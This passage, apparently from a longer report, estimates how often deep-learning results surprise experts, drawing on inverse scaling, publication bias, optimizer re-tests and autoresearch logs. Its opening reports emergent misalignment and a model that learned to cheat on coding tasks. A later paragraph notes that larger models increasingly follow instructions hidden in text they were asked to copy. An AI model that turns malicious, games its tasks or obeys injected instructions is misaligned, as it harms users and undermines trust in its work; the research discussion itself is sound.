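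The problem is worse when a result has a simple explanation. In the 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans points out that a well-behaved assistant would be unlikely to write insecure code without saying so, while a malicious one would be more likely to. Each training step therefore makes the assistant slightly more malicious, and nothing in the examples pushes the other way. People who hear this may feel that they could have predicted the result, but the survey suggests that most of them would not have. Evans ended the talk by asking whether researchers can learn to predict such behaviors instead of finding them by accident.

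A result of this kind can surprise people only once. Within months, other groups trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and found misalignment rates of up to 40 percent. According to Evans, researchers at the AI company Anthropic also found the effect in a set-up much closer to the company's real training, where a model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. By then many researchers would have expected a result like this. A list of celebrated results includes the first experiment but usually omits the less surprising ones that follow, which should also be counted in the total when estimating how often results surprise experts.

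### Paying people to find surprises

Larger language models do better than smaller ones on most tasks, and researchers have come to expect this. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered a pool of $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that the contest drew 99 entries over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000. The judges awarded no second or grand prizes, largely because the entries did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in the real world.

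Many of the winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model must write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely than smaller ones to finish it with the familiar "fonder". In another, the model is told to treat pi as 462 and give its first digit, and larger models are more likely to answer 3. The organizers tested every entry on private models that the entrants couldn't use, so that a trend peculiar to one company's models would not win. They also paid workers to answer a sample of the questions to check the labels, since an entrant could produce inverse scaling by marking wrong answers as correct.

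Eleven of the 99 entries won, but this 11 percent success rate doesn't measure how often results surprise experts. Entrants had to submit a graph of how GPT-3 models of several sizes performed, so they saw a trend before entering and mostly didn't submit ideas that failed this test. If people tried ten ideas for every one they submitted, the success rate per idea was about 1 percent. The judges also selected directly for surprise. They scored each entry on how unexpected the trend was, along with its novelty and importance, so an entry could show inverse scaling and still lose.

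It is also unclear who was surprised. Each entrant had to explain why they expected the task to show inverse scaling. Some may have written the explanation after looking at the graph, but others seem to have reasoned from a known weakness, such as language models' tendency to repeat memorized phrases. For them, a successful entry confirmed a prediction that most other people would not have made. The contest therefore shows that a deliberate search can find about a dozen striking exceptions to a well-supported rule within months, and some entrants probably predicted the exceptions they found.

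*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models of at most 10 billion parameters with models of at least 70 billion on a fixed set of 1,485 problems from five standard tests. The small models did better on 115 problems, or 7.7 percent, and the share ranged from 3.9 to 11.3 percent across the tests. This rate has a proper denominator, because nobody wrote the problems to defeat large models. But it counts exceptions to a trend, and not every exception is a surprise. A forecaster who gave the small models an 8 percent chance of winning on each problem would have been about right overall. The small models' average lead of 28 percentage points on the 115 problems is probably an overestimate, because those problems were selected for having higher scores from the small models.

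### Surprises that reversed

Many of the prize-winning trends did not continue in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) retested the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest of these was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, scores fell as the models grew and then rose again, and on the remaining one they rose throughout. McKenzie and colleagues later added GPT-4 results for six of the tasks.

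| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM, as size grows | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | solve an easy equation after examples with misleadingly similar answers | improves | nearly perfect |
| Modus Tollens | recognise a valid logical argument | worsens, then improves | nearly perfect |
| Hindsight Neglect | judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out | worsens, then improves | perfect |
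| Into the Unknown | choose the fact that adds new information | worsens | good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | break a repeating pattern when told to | worsens | mixed |
| Memo Trap | give a famous quotation a different ending | worsens, then improves slightly | worse than chance |

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither and guess at random. Medium-sized models do the distractor, such as completing the familiar quotation, and so give wrong answers consistently. The largest models can do the real task. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it, but it fits the finding that one worked example in the prompt ended inverse scaling on the four remaining tasks.

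Performance can also improve with model size and then get worse. One task tested whether models would ignore instructions hidden in a text they were supposed to copy. Performance improved at first because the smallest models couldn't copy the text reliably. Beyond about 10²¹ training operations, it declined as models got better at following instructions, including the hidden ones. Someone who had tested only small models would have predicted continued improvement.

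The number of surprises in these follow-up tests depends on how we define a surprise. Suppose a forecaster had read the contest results and predicted that all eleven trends would continue with PaLM. If a trend counts as broken whenever scores turn upward, the forecaster was wrong about seven. But McKenzie and colleagues note that on four of the six tasks where scores recovered, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. If the forecaster had predicted only that the largest model would score below the smallest, they were wrong about three at most.

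### What a list of cases can show

The famous cases refute the claim that experts can predict every deep learning experiment, since one well-documented counterexample is enough. They also give some idea of how large surprises get. On the Modus Tollens task, most families of models went from nearly 100 percent accuracy at small sizes to nearly zero at large ones. Jordan measured a run-to-run spread of only a fraction of a percentage point for image classifiers after long training, so noise of that kind cannot explain a change this large.

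The reported effect sizes are probably exaggerated, though, because people notice an effect where it is strongest. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question was "yes", so a model that merely came to prefer "no" would fall from a perfect score to zero. The 20 percent rate for emergent misalignment comes from eight questions that the researchers had selected, and a referee noted that it dropped considerably on another 48 that they had fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also points out that reported rates depend on the training data, the model and the training set-up. The effect survives these checks, but a typical measurement would be smaller than the famous one.

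The cases may also suggest where surprises are likely. Double descent appeared when researchers used more parameters than the textbooks recommended, grokking appeared when they trained for longer than usual, and the prize trends reversed in models larger than any in the contest. In each case a rule failed outside the range where people had tested it. That may be a good reason to widen forecasts when an experiment goes beyond earlier ones, but the list can't show by how much, because many rules do hold outside their tested range and those successes rarely become famous.

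A list of famous surprises sets only a lower limit on how often surprises occur, and that limit is too low to help anyone decide whether to skip an experiment. The list would look the same if all the remaining experiments had matched their forecasts, or if a third of them had produced milder surprises that nobody thought worth retelling.

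## Evidence from the published literature

Ordinary papers are a much larger sample than the famous results, and researchers in several fields have measured how much papers differ from the work behind them. Most have measured publication bias, the tendency of authors and journals to publish some kinds of result, usually positive ones, more often than others. A positive result supports the hypothesis or shows that a new method works. It may or may not be surprising, so the strength of this bias is not the same as the selection ratio for surprises.

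### Success rates in machine learning papers

The most detailed count of positive and negative results in machine learning comes from its use in physics. Engineers describe the flow of air and water with partial differential equations. Standard numerical programs solve these accurately but often slowly, so many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) collected all 400 articles that had cited one well-known paper on the subject by June 2023, and kept the 232 whose abstracts mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these abstracts, 220 (94.8 percent) mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative results.

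This sample is only roughly random, because people who cite a successful paper may be working on similar methods. Authors also write abstracts to attract readers, so a paper with a positive abstract may still report failures in the body.

For a separate review, McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every paper that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the speed with that of a standard method. They searched the publications of 258 authors and the articles citing two key papers, and found 82 that qualified. In 76, the authors claimed to beat the standard method, in 4 they reported doing worse, and in 2 the results were similar or mixed.

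Most of the 76 claims rested on weak baselines, meaning that the standard method in the comparison was slower than it needed to be. McGreivy and Hakim counted a comparison as fair only if it matched the two methods in accuracy or running time and used an efficient standard method. In 60 of the 76 papers (79 percent), the comparison broke at least one of these rules. Many papers timed the very accurate program that produced their training data, although a coarser and faster run of the same program might have been as accurate as the network.

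McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method beat the network in seven, reversing the published results. In one of the other three, a reported thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold. The ten came mostly from highly cited papers on simple equations, so the share of reversals may be different for the other 66.

Physics-informed neural networks, a popular type of network for these equations, are well known to be much slower than standard programs. McGreivy and Hakim collected 60 papers that used them on fluid problems, and only 7 mentioned their speed relative to standard methods anywhere in the text. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods put the comparison in the abstract. This contrast is somewhat unfair, because a paper needed a speed comparison to be among the 76 at all, but it is still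 striking that the other 53 papers left speed out. Their authors almost certainly expected the networks to be slower, so here the bias removed unsurprising results.

These figures carry over only partly to the rest of deep learning. McGreivy and Hakim attribute some of the weak baselines to machine learning researchers' lack of expertise in numerical methods, which matters less when the baseline is another neural network. The 94.8 percent figure also has an innocent explanation that probably applies across the field. Researchers whose method fails can change it and try again, and the paper describes the version that worked. Almost all of a field's papers could therefore be positive even if nobody ever hid a finished project. The missing failures would be runs inside successful projects, and counting papers doesn't show how many of those there were.

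### Registered reports

Psychologists have measured the bias more directly with registered reports, which journals accept before any results exist. Gencoglu and colleagues proposed the same scheme for deep learning. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of 152 standard papers, but in only 44 percent of the 71 registered reports available in November 2018.

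The odds of a positive result are 24 to 1 in standard papers and about 0.8 to 1 in registered reports, a ratio of roughly 30. If registered reports show what the standard papers would have found without any bias, a positive result was about 30 times as likely as a negative one to end up in a standard paper. This estimate is rough because only about six of the 152 standard papers (4 percent) reported negative results. With ten, the ratio would be 18. The ratio also reflects both researchers who leave negative results unpublished and researchers who analyse the same data in different ways until something positive appears. Scheel and colleagues think registered reports plausibly reduce one or both of these practices.

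Researchers might also choose the registered format for ideas they doubt or find less interesting, but two other studies make this less likely to be the whole explanation. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two similar standard papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports no less novel or creative.

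Writing down a hypothesis in advance may not be enough to remove the bias. In ordinary preregistration, researchers post their hypotheses and plans before collecting data, but the journal still decides whether to publish after seeing the results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 psychology studies preregistered this way with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. Two earlier comparisons had found a lower share (48 against 66 percent, and 64 against 79 percent), but both counted registered reports, which journals agree to publish before the results are known, among the preregistered studies. The early commitment to publish therefore seems to matter more than the written prediction. For the same reason, a collection of recorded predictions gives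 a biased rate of surprise if someone chose which ones to print after learning the outcomes.

Machine learning has no figure comparable to the 44 percent. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) reports that major conferences had held several workshops that accepted only preregistered work, but nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the preregistered ideas succeeded. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) says that preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, partly because the field moves fast and researchers need to stay flexible.

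Bell and Kampman discuss a related objection, that researchers can hardly predict the best settings for a network when the search is meant to find them. They suggest that researchers register the search procedure instead, or run preliminary experiments and keep them clearly separate from the final test. The preliminary runs would still go uncounted, though.

The psychology result shows that almost all published findings in a field can be positive even when more than half of the hypotheses fail under a fairer test. The number doesn't transfer to deep learning, because psychologists usually test a stated hypothesis on people who are slow and expensive to recruit, while deep learning researchers can run many variants and seldom state a hypothesis.

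### Trials with a complete record

The best way to measure publication bias is to compare published studies with a full list of similar ones. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, did this for nudges, which are small changes in how officials or researchers present a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. Two units that run nudge trials, one for the US federal government and one mostly for American cities, gave them the results of every trial since 2015. Of these 165 trials, 126 were suitable randomized experiments, which covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos compared these with 26 published trials from two reviews that met the same criteria.

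On average, the published nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the complete record. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, since academics more often approached people in person and the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

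In a 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no statistically significant result was a tenth as likely to reach a journal as one with a significant result, although the standard error of this estimate was as large as the estimate itself. The exaggeration from this selection depended on sample size. The typical nudge group in the published trials had 484 people, so a measured effect had to be about 4.4 points to count as significant. If a nudge's true effect were 1.4 points, every significant positive result from such a trial would be at least three times the true effect. The government trials typically had about 10,000 people per group, so an effect of just over half a point was enough to be significant.

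Academics wrote up only 16 of the 126 government trials, and they too seem to have strongly preferred significant results. But the average effect in those 16 was 1.0 points, slightly below the average for all 126. Selecting significant results changes the average much less when the measurements are precise.

This calculation applies to machine learning with little change. Jordan measured a spread of 0.15 points after long training, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, and a gain must exceed roughly 0.4 to stand out from the noise. If a new method really adds 0.1 points and its inventors publish only when the measured gain passes that threshold, the published gain will be at least four times the true gain. Researchers who train each version ten times can detect much smaller gains and will exaggerate them less.

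Publication bias also seems to cause surprises. Before releasing their results, DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 academics, students, officials and others to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median prediction was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. DellaVigna and Linos suspect that people relied too much on the published studies they knew. Among the 28 respondents who worked in nudge units, the median was 1.95 points. They had seen ordinary trials, though they had no overall estimate to consult. The equivalent comparison in machine learning would be between researchers who have watched many of their own laboratory's runs fail and people who mainly read papers.

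Bias against negative results differs greatly between fields. For antidepressants, *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98 percent of positive trials are published, compared with 48 percent of negative ones. The ratio is about 2, compared with about 10 for nudges and 30 for psychology. These ratios don't measure exactly the same thing, but they vary too much to use any one of them as an estimate for deep learning.

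### Positive results and surprising results

All these studies measure whether a result was positive. To convert that into a rate of surprise, we would also need to know what the researchers expected. Haeffel (2022) observes that nearly all published psychology studies confirm their initial hypothesis, and calls this a winning streak. Someone who judged by the journals alone would conclude that psychologists are almost never surprised.

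Hypotheses failed in 4 percent of the standard papers and 56 percent of the registered reports. The rate of surprise in the registered reports could be far below 56 percent, because a psychologist may test an idea that she gives only a 40 percent chance of being right. If every failure did surprise the people who proposed the hypothesis, the selection formula would give a selection ratio of about one thirtieth, and the bias would hide nearly all surprises.

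A bias toward positive results removes from the literature both failures that researchers expected, such as a long shot that didn't work, and failures that surprised them because they believed in the idea. The table shows two imaginary fields that each run 1,000 experiments and publish every success and no failures.

| Researchers expected | Result | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|---|
| success | success | 150 | 150 |
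| failure | success | 50 | 50 |
| success | failure | 100 | 350 |
| failure | failure | 700 | 450 |
| **Surprises among all experiments** | | 15% | 40% |
| **Surprises among published experiments** | | 25% | 25% |

Fields A and B each publish 200 successes, 50 of which were surprises. This published rate of 25% is higher than the true rate of surprise in field A and lower than the true rate in field B. In general, publishing only successes raises the apparent rate of surprise when successes are more surprising than failures, and lowers it when failures are more surprising. How strongly a field prefers positive results affects the size of the distortion but not its direction.

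Deep learning probably resembles field A when we count single runs and field B when we count projects. Nearly all the runs in Karpathy's autoresearch experiment failed, and anyone who had watched the first hundred would have expected most of the rest to fail. But people seldom spend months on an idea they expect to fail, so an abandoned project is more likely than a failed run to have surprised the people working on it. The same journals could therefore overstate how often runs surprise experts and understate how often projects do.

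### Re-tests of published improvements

Retests of published improvements at least have a recorded claim to compare with the result. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, is a good subject because people have proposed so many changes to it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tried more than 40 of these changes in a single program with the same training procedure. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. They wrote that the changes might show a "surprising lack of generalization" to other programs and tasks, so the result seems to have surprised them.

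*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) reports a similar result five years later. It tests 20 changes proposed since the first study, using models with 1.2 billion parameters, more than five times as many as in the first study. Only two of the 20 passed a strict statistical test corrected for the number of changes tried, and one of them failed in a model with 3 billion parameters. Training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with each of three random seeds, so one unlucky seed cannot explain the failure.

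By 2026 the general pattern was predictable. Someone who had read the 2021 study and forecast "no clear gain" for each of the 20 changes would have been wrong about only two. The test was strict, so some of the other 18 may bring small gains that it could not detect. The breakdown at 3 billion parameters was probably a surprise, since the same change had just passed at 1.2 billion. A researcher who relied on the pattern could have skipped many of the small runs but would still have needed the larger one.

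Re-tests of optimizers, the rules for adjusting a network's parameters during training, show why published gains shrink. LAMB's inventors reported that it beat the older Adam when training on very large batches of data. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) found that careful tuning of Adam was enough to beat the published results for both optimizers. With batches of 32,768 examples, Adam reached a loss of 1.277, lower than LAMB's 1.342.

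*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, a variant of Adam that most language model developers use. Many of their inventors had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The study comes from Marin, a project that posts reports on its language model experiments online. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately, in models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and measured how much text each needed to reach the same loss. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best ones were only 1.1 times as fast in the largest models.

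A twofold speed-up would halve the training text needed, while a speed-up of 1.1 would reduce it by only 9 percent. The fastest optimizers also do more computing at each step. Wen and colleagues cite work showing that good programming can keep this increase under 10 percent, but an increase close to that limit would cancel most of the 9 percent reduction. The difference between the claimed speed-up and the one found in the re-test could easily change a developer's decision to switch.

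Much of the claimed advantage over AdamW came from poor settings for AdamW. Several earlier papers had taken these settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) in that recipe, which made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. The inventors' measurements may have been accurate for the settings they used, but readers were wrong to expect the same gain over a well-tuned AdamW.

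Other choices also affect which optimizer performs best. The ranking can change during a run, so a comparison made halfway through may not match the final result. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimizer with moderate amounts of training text, but two others overtook it when they used at least eight times the standard amount for a model's size. Their results also conflict with a study by Semenov and colleagues from the same year, in which two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main cause is that Semenov and colleagues trained their small models on much smaller batches. An expert who knew one study thoroughly could still have mispredicted the results of the other.

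These re-tests are better evidence about surprise than the original papers, since the claims were already on record and the new tests covered many methods at once. They still don't give a base rate, because people re-test methods that have attracted attention, and a study that overturns popular claims may be easier to publish than one that confirms them. The methods' inventors also reported what they had measured, not what they expected elsewhere, so nobody knows how wide a range they would have given for a different model or a better baseline. The most useful lesson for a forecaster is to expect published gains to shrink, and to shrink more if the baseline had little tuning or the new model is much larger.

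### Proposals to publish failures

Karl and colleagues want to correct the record by publishing more negative results. They argue that machine learning reviewers rely too heavily on whether a new method beats the best existing one, which discourages researchers from trying risky ideas. They propose special conference tracks, money for re-tests, and sections in which competition winners describe what they tried without success. They also suggest that reviewers first judge each paper with its results removed. That would reduce bias among reviewers, but authors would already know their results, and many might still not submit a failure.

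The most serious objection they discuss is that a failure in one setting proves little, because the cause may be a bug or poor tuning. They answer that a success may equally depend on lucky settings or a convenient choice of data, and the optimizer re-tests support this. However, one properly checked success shows that a method can work, while a method that fails once might still have worked with other settings. A convincing negative result therefore usually needs more experiments than a convincing positive one, and researchers have less reason to run them.

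Critics also worry that negative papers would lower the quality of the literature, that reviewers would adopt another crude measure of merit, and that journals would favor failures on fashionable topics. Karl and colleagues accept that the average paper that reports an improvement is likely to matter more, and they don't want negative results to become the majority. They reply to the other two concerns that positive papers already have the same problems and that careful reviewing can limit them.

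Karl and colleagues say that a very predictable negative result is generally not worth publishing, while a positive result need not be surprising. These criteria make sense for readers with limited time, but they would create a new bias in the published rate of surprise. If field A in the table published all its successes and only its surprising failures, 150 of its 300 published results would be surprises. The apparent rate would rise from 25 to 50 percent, further from the true rate of 15 percent. In field B, it would rise from 25 to 73 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent.

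Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues for including more of the dull failures. People used to leave failures unpublished partly because finding a report of one took longer than trying the idea again. Language models can now search enormous numbers of reports quickly. Lee also argues that models trained on mostly positive papers may overestimate how often experiments succeed, and cites a study in which adding failed chemical reactions to the training data made a model's predictions more accurate. To test this, Lee proposes asking models to predict the outcomes of several hundred completed clinical trials, with and without records of related failures.

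Lee concedes that the general argument is untested, that researchers have little incentive to report failures, and that a flood of careless reports could be worse than the present silence. Machine learning is especially prone to the last problem because failed runs are so easy to produce. Lee's example of a failure that may teach nothing is a preliminary computational experiment that did not converge, and many abandoned training runs are of this kind. Anyone calculating the base rate of surprise still has to count such runs, even though they may not deserve a paper.

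## Evidence from complete experiment records

Some projects record every run. The selection ratio is then 1, so the share of surprises in the record is the true share for that project. The remaining problem is identifying the surprises, because these records seldom include what anyone expected.

### Marin's public log

Marin, the project behind the optimizer re-test by Wen and colleagues, develops language models in the open and records every step from raw data to finished model, including failed experiments. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the log holds settings, code versions, datasets and scores, so anyone can retrace the training.

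Each Marin experiment has a public page, called an issue, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Marin's *Experiments* describes an experiment as a unit of inquiry with "a particular hypothesis or goal". Marin's guidelines ask contributors to state the problem and what has to happen before the issue can be closed, but a researcher can do both without predicting anything. For example, if the problem is to choose a tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model, the issue can be closed once one is chosen, and nobody has to say beforehand which one they expect to work best.

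Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists about three dozen experiments, and 16 of them have a written conclusion. These 16 make a small sample with a simple rule, which is to take every experiment on the page that has a conclusion. None of the 16 conclusions contains a prediction. They divide as follows:

| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| No major difference | 4 |
| Described as surprising | 1 |
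| A preference, fix or trade-off, with no sign of what the team expected | 11 |

The surprising result was that the best settings for the AdamW optimizer stayed almost the same across three setups. If the team always wrote "surprisingly" when a result surprised them, the rate would be 1 in 16, but a sample this small is consistent with a true rate from under 1 percent to 30 percent. Researchers writing a one-line conclusion have little reason to mention their surprise, so the count is probably too low.

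The four null results are hard to classify. Three of them tested whether a model improves if the last stage of its training includes reformatted text from Wikipedia, scientific preprints or Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The three issues have consecutive numbers, so the team probably planned them together. It presumably thought at least one source might help, but a researcher can think an idea is worth testing and still expect it to fail.

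Another experiment, Marin's *High Quality Many Epochs vs. Lower quality fewer epoch*, compared a large text collection with a smaller, more carefully selected one to find out whether quality or fewer repetitions matters more. Both models trained on 42 billion tokens (word fragments). One went through the large collection of about 20 billion tokens 2.1 times, while the other would have had to go through its 1.26 billion tokens about 33 times. The large collection was better on every measure. The stated goal does not indicate which result the researchers expected. Many readers will think 33 repetitions were obviously too many, but they are judging with the result already known.

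The list is also less complete than the log behind it. It includes only experiments with at least one run or report, and someone edits it by hand after a script compiles it. About 20 of the listed experiments have no written conclusion. People may be quicker to write one when the result is clear or useful, which would create a milder form of publication bias.

Automatic summaries don't solve this yet. Marin also posts an overview of its issues written by a language model, with a warning not to trust it without checking. The overview lists one issue as closed in two different months and another as both closed and open. It also reports no significant difference between several ways of extracting text from web pages, but according to the hand-edited page, preserving some of the formatting helps. A count based on the overview would therefore include one more null result than a count based on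 the hand-edited page.

A better count would require reading what researchers wrote in each issue before the runs finished, since they may have mentioned a guess there. Marin's team has at least once published a numerical forecast before launching a large run (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*), but it did not usually do this for the 16 conclusions.

### Counts from automated research

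Autoresearch loops produce fuller records than most people keep, because the agent routinely logs each change. In Karpathy's version, the agent trains a small model for about five minutes with each change and judges the change by the loss on a fixed set of validation text.

VentureBeat reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in Karpathy's two-day run, and about 20 of them helped. Together, those 20 cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, although Karpathy had thought the program was already well tuned. The 20 include only changes that worked in combination and carried over to larger models, so the agent may have kept more during the run.

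Shorter runs of the same loop had higher success rates. Garry's List reproduces a progress chart from the project that shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. The list of improvements starts with the unmodified program, so probably 14 changes succeeded. VentureBeat also describes a user who ran the loop overnight on a small desktop computer. Of 35 experiments, 7 succeeded and 26 failed or crashed, which leaves two unaccounted for.

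Each of these logs may be complete, but people chose which runs to post. As Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, announced that 37 overnight experiments on company data had produced a 19 percent gain. Someone whose agent found nothing overnight would have had less reason to tell anyone, so the success rate in posted logs can be higher than the rate across all runs.

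Two studies from 2026 found much higher success rates than Karpathy's two-day run. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) analysed public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that takes the program behind a leading published result and tries to improve its score. In the first two iterations, 70 percent of the changes helped, but from the sixth iteration on, only 43 percent did.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) used a similar loop on a different kind of problem. One language model wrote programs that controlled all the characters in a simple game, such as one that involves collecting apples and cleaning a river. A second model, acting as the researcher, rewrote the first model's instructions, feedback and tools, and kept a new version if the characters scored higher. Of 100 logged iterations, 7 were runs of the unmodified system, 47 were improvements that the researcher model kept,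 and 46 were failures that it discarded.

| Record | Changes tried | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, two-day run | about 700 | about 20 | 3% |
| Karpathy, progress chart | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Overnight run on a desktop computer | 35 | 7 | 20% |
| AutoSOTA, iteration 6 and later | – | – | 43% |
| Gallego, 12 runs | 93 | 47 | 51% |
| AutoSOTA, iterations 1 and 2 | – | – | 70% |

### Why the share kept varies

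Much of the variation comes from how well tuned the starting point was. Gallego's loop began with what he calls a "deliberately weak baseline". On one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs scored 0.03 with the original set-up and 2.52 after the researcher model's changes. When a system works that badly, many different changes will improve it. Karpathy's agent, by contrast, had to improve a program that an expert had already spent a long time on.

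The AutoSOTA logs are better evidence for this explanation because they show the success rate falling as the same system improves the same kind of program. The average gain from a successful change also fell, from 3.6 percent in the early iterations to 0.3 percent in the later ones. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar decline in a project where an agent ran more than 200 experiments over several weeks. The agent improved the target score by 52 percent, and most of that gain came in the first 50 experiments.

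However, a weak starting point doesn't guarantee a high success rate. Gallego also tried the loop with a much smaller model writing the game programs. These programs failed completely at first, yet the researcher model kept only 6 of 19 versions in one run and 9 of 17 in another. Many plausible changes did not help because the small model could not carry out complicated instructions.

Luck also raises the share kept, and does so much more in short runs than in long ones. Suppose that no change has any real effect and that scores differ only because of noise. The loop keeps a change whenever its score is the best so far. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. After one run of the original program and 700 useless changes, the loop would have kept on average

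1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6

of them, or less than 1 percent. Gallego's 100 iterations came from 12 separate runs, with between 3 and 18 iterations each. The same sum over those 12 runs is about 19, which is a fifth of the changes tried. Luck cannot account for most of the 47 improvements, since the total gains were large, and the number of lucky ones was probably well below 19, because harmful changes seldom set records. But a loop that restarts often will always seem more successful than one long loop.

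Some of the improvements in Karpathy's logs were probably lucky too. Karpathy later noted that the gain from one change on the chart, a "warm-up" in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training, did not reproduce. The caption in Garry's List describes every discarded change as correctly discarded, but one noisy run per change can't establish that either. A user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would "spoil" the validation set, since the agent might fit the quirks of that particular text. The speed-up on a larger model suggests that most of the 20 changes were real improvements, at least taken together.

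The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Ji and Ding count crashes and timeouts as failures. Gallego's system automatically rewrote any game program that failed its safety check or a short trial, and these failures don't appear among the 46. Zhang's agent had to test each experiment for a couple of training steps before launching it, which caught errors in 18 percent of planned experiments. At that rate, a project that launched 200 experiments would have planned about 244. Leaving out the 44 that failed the test would raise a 10 percent success rate to 12 percent.

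To save money, Zhang's automated research agent works from a short memory file that holds its most important results and its 15 most recent decisions. When the list of results exceeds 1,200 characters, the agent deletes the oldest entry. Zhang compares this to how human researchers remember milestones and forget routine details. The comparison is apt, so such an agent's own account of how often its experiments surprised it would reintroduce the selection effects of human memory. The full training logs would be a better source.

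### Online A/B tests

Internet companies have kept similar records for much longer. In an A/B test, a company shows the current version of a page to one random group of users and a changed version to another, then compares a measure such as clicks or revenue. Ron Kohavi, who led experimentation at Microsoft, and Stefan Thomke published success rates in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017). Across Microsoft, about a third of the tested ideas had a positive effect, a third had no clear effect and a third did harm. At Google and at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, 10 to 20 percent of experiments had positive results.

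The lower rates at the search engines fit the pattern in autoresearch. Engineers had been tuning both products for years, so the easy improvements were gone. Luck also affects the A/B figures less, because each test compares large groups of users and the company can set a strict threshold. Some ideas that don't help still pass by chance. If 10 percent of ideas really help, the tests detect 80 percent of those, and 2.5 percent of the others pass, then 22 percent of the apparent successes are false.

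Kohavi and Thomke's best-known example of a surprising result includes some evidence of what people expected. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested changing how the search engine displayed ad headlines. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and an engineer tested it only after more than six months. Revenue rose by 12 percent, which was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. The increase set off an automatic alarm for results that look too good to be true, which usually turn out to be bugs.

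Bing's managers gave the idea low priority before anyone knew the result, so the ranking is useful evidence of what they expected. They made no numerical forecast, but they would not have waited six months if they had expected revenue to rise 12 percent. They also ranked hundreds of other ideas. Comparing all those rankings with the test results would show how often an idea did much better or worse than its priority implied, which would be closer to a rate of surprise than a collection of stories like this one.

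The success rates don't measure how often the teams were surprised. Teams build a feature because they think it will help, so two-thirds of the tests at Microsoft disappointed somebody, but a manager who knew the company's record would have expected most tests to disappoint. The rates also come from changes to websites, and there is no reason to expect the same rates in deep learning.

### Success rates and surprise rates

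The difference is largest in Karpathy's two-day run. The agent proposed each change because it might lower the loss. If we treat every proposal as a prediction of success, about 680 of the 700 results in the complete log were surprises, or 97 percent. For someone who expected every change to fail, only 3 percent were surprises.

A success rate puts an upper limit on how often a sensible forecaster would get the direction of a result wrong. Suppose a forecaster knows that a share p of changes succeed but can't tell which ones will. The best policy is to predict the more common outcome every time, which is wrong for a share p or 1 − p of changes, whichever is smaller. A forecaster who can partly tell good changes from bad should do better.

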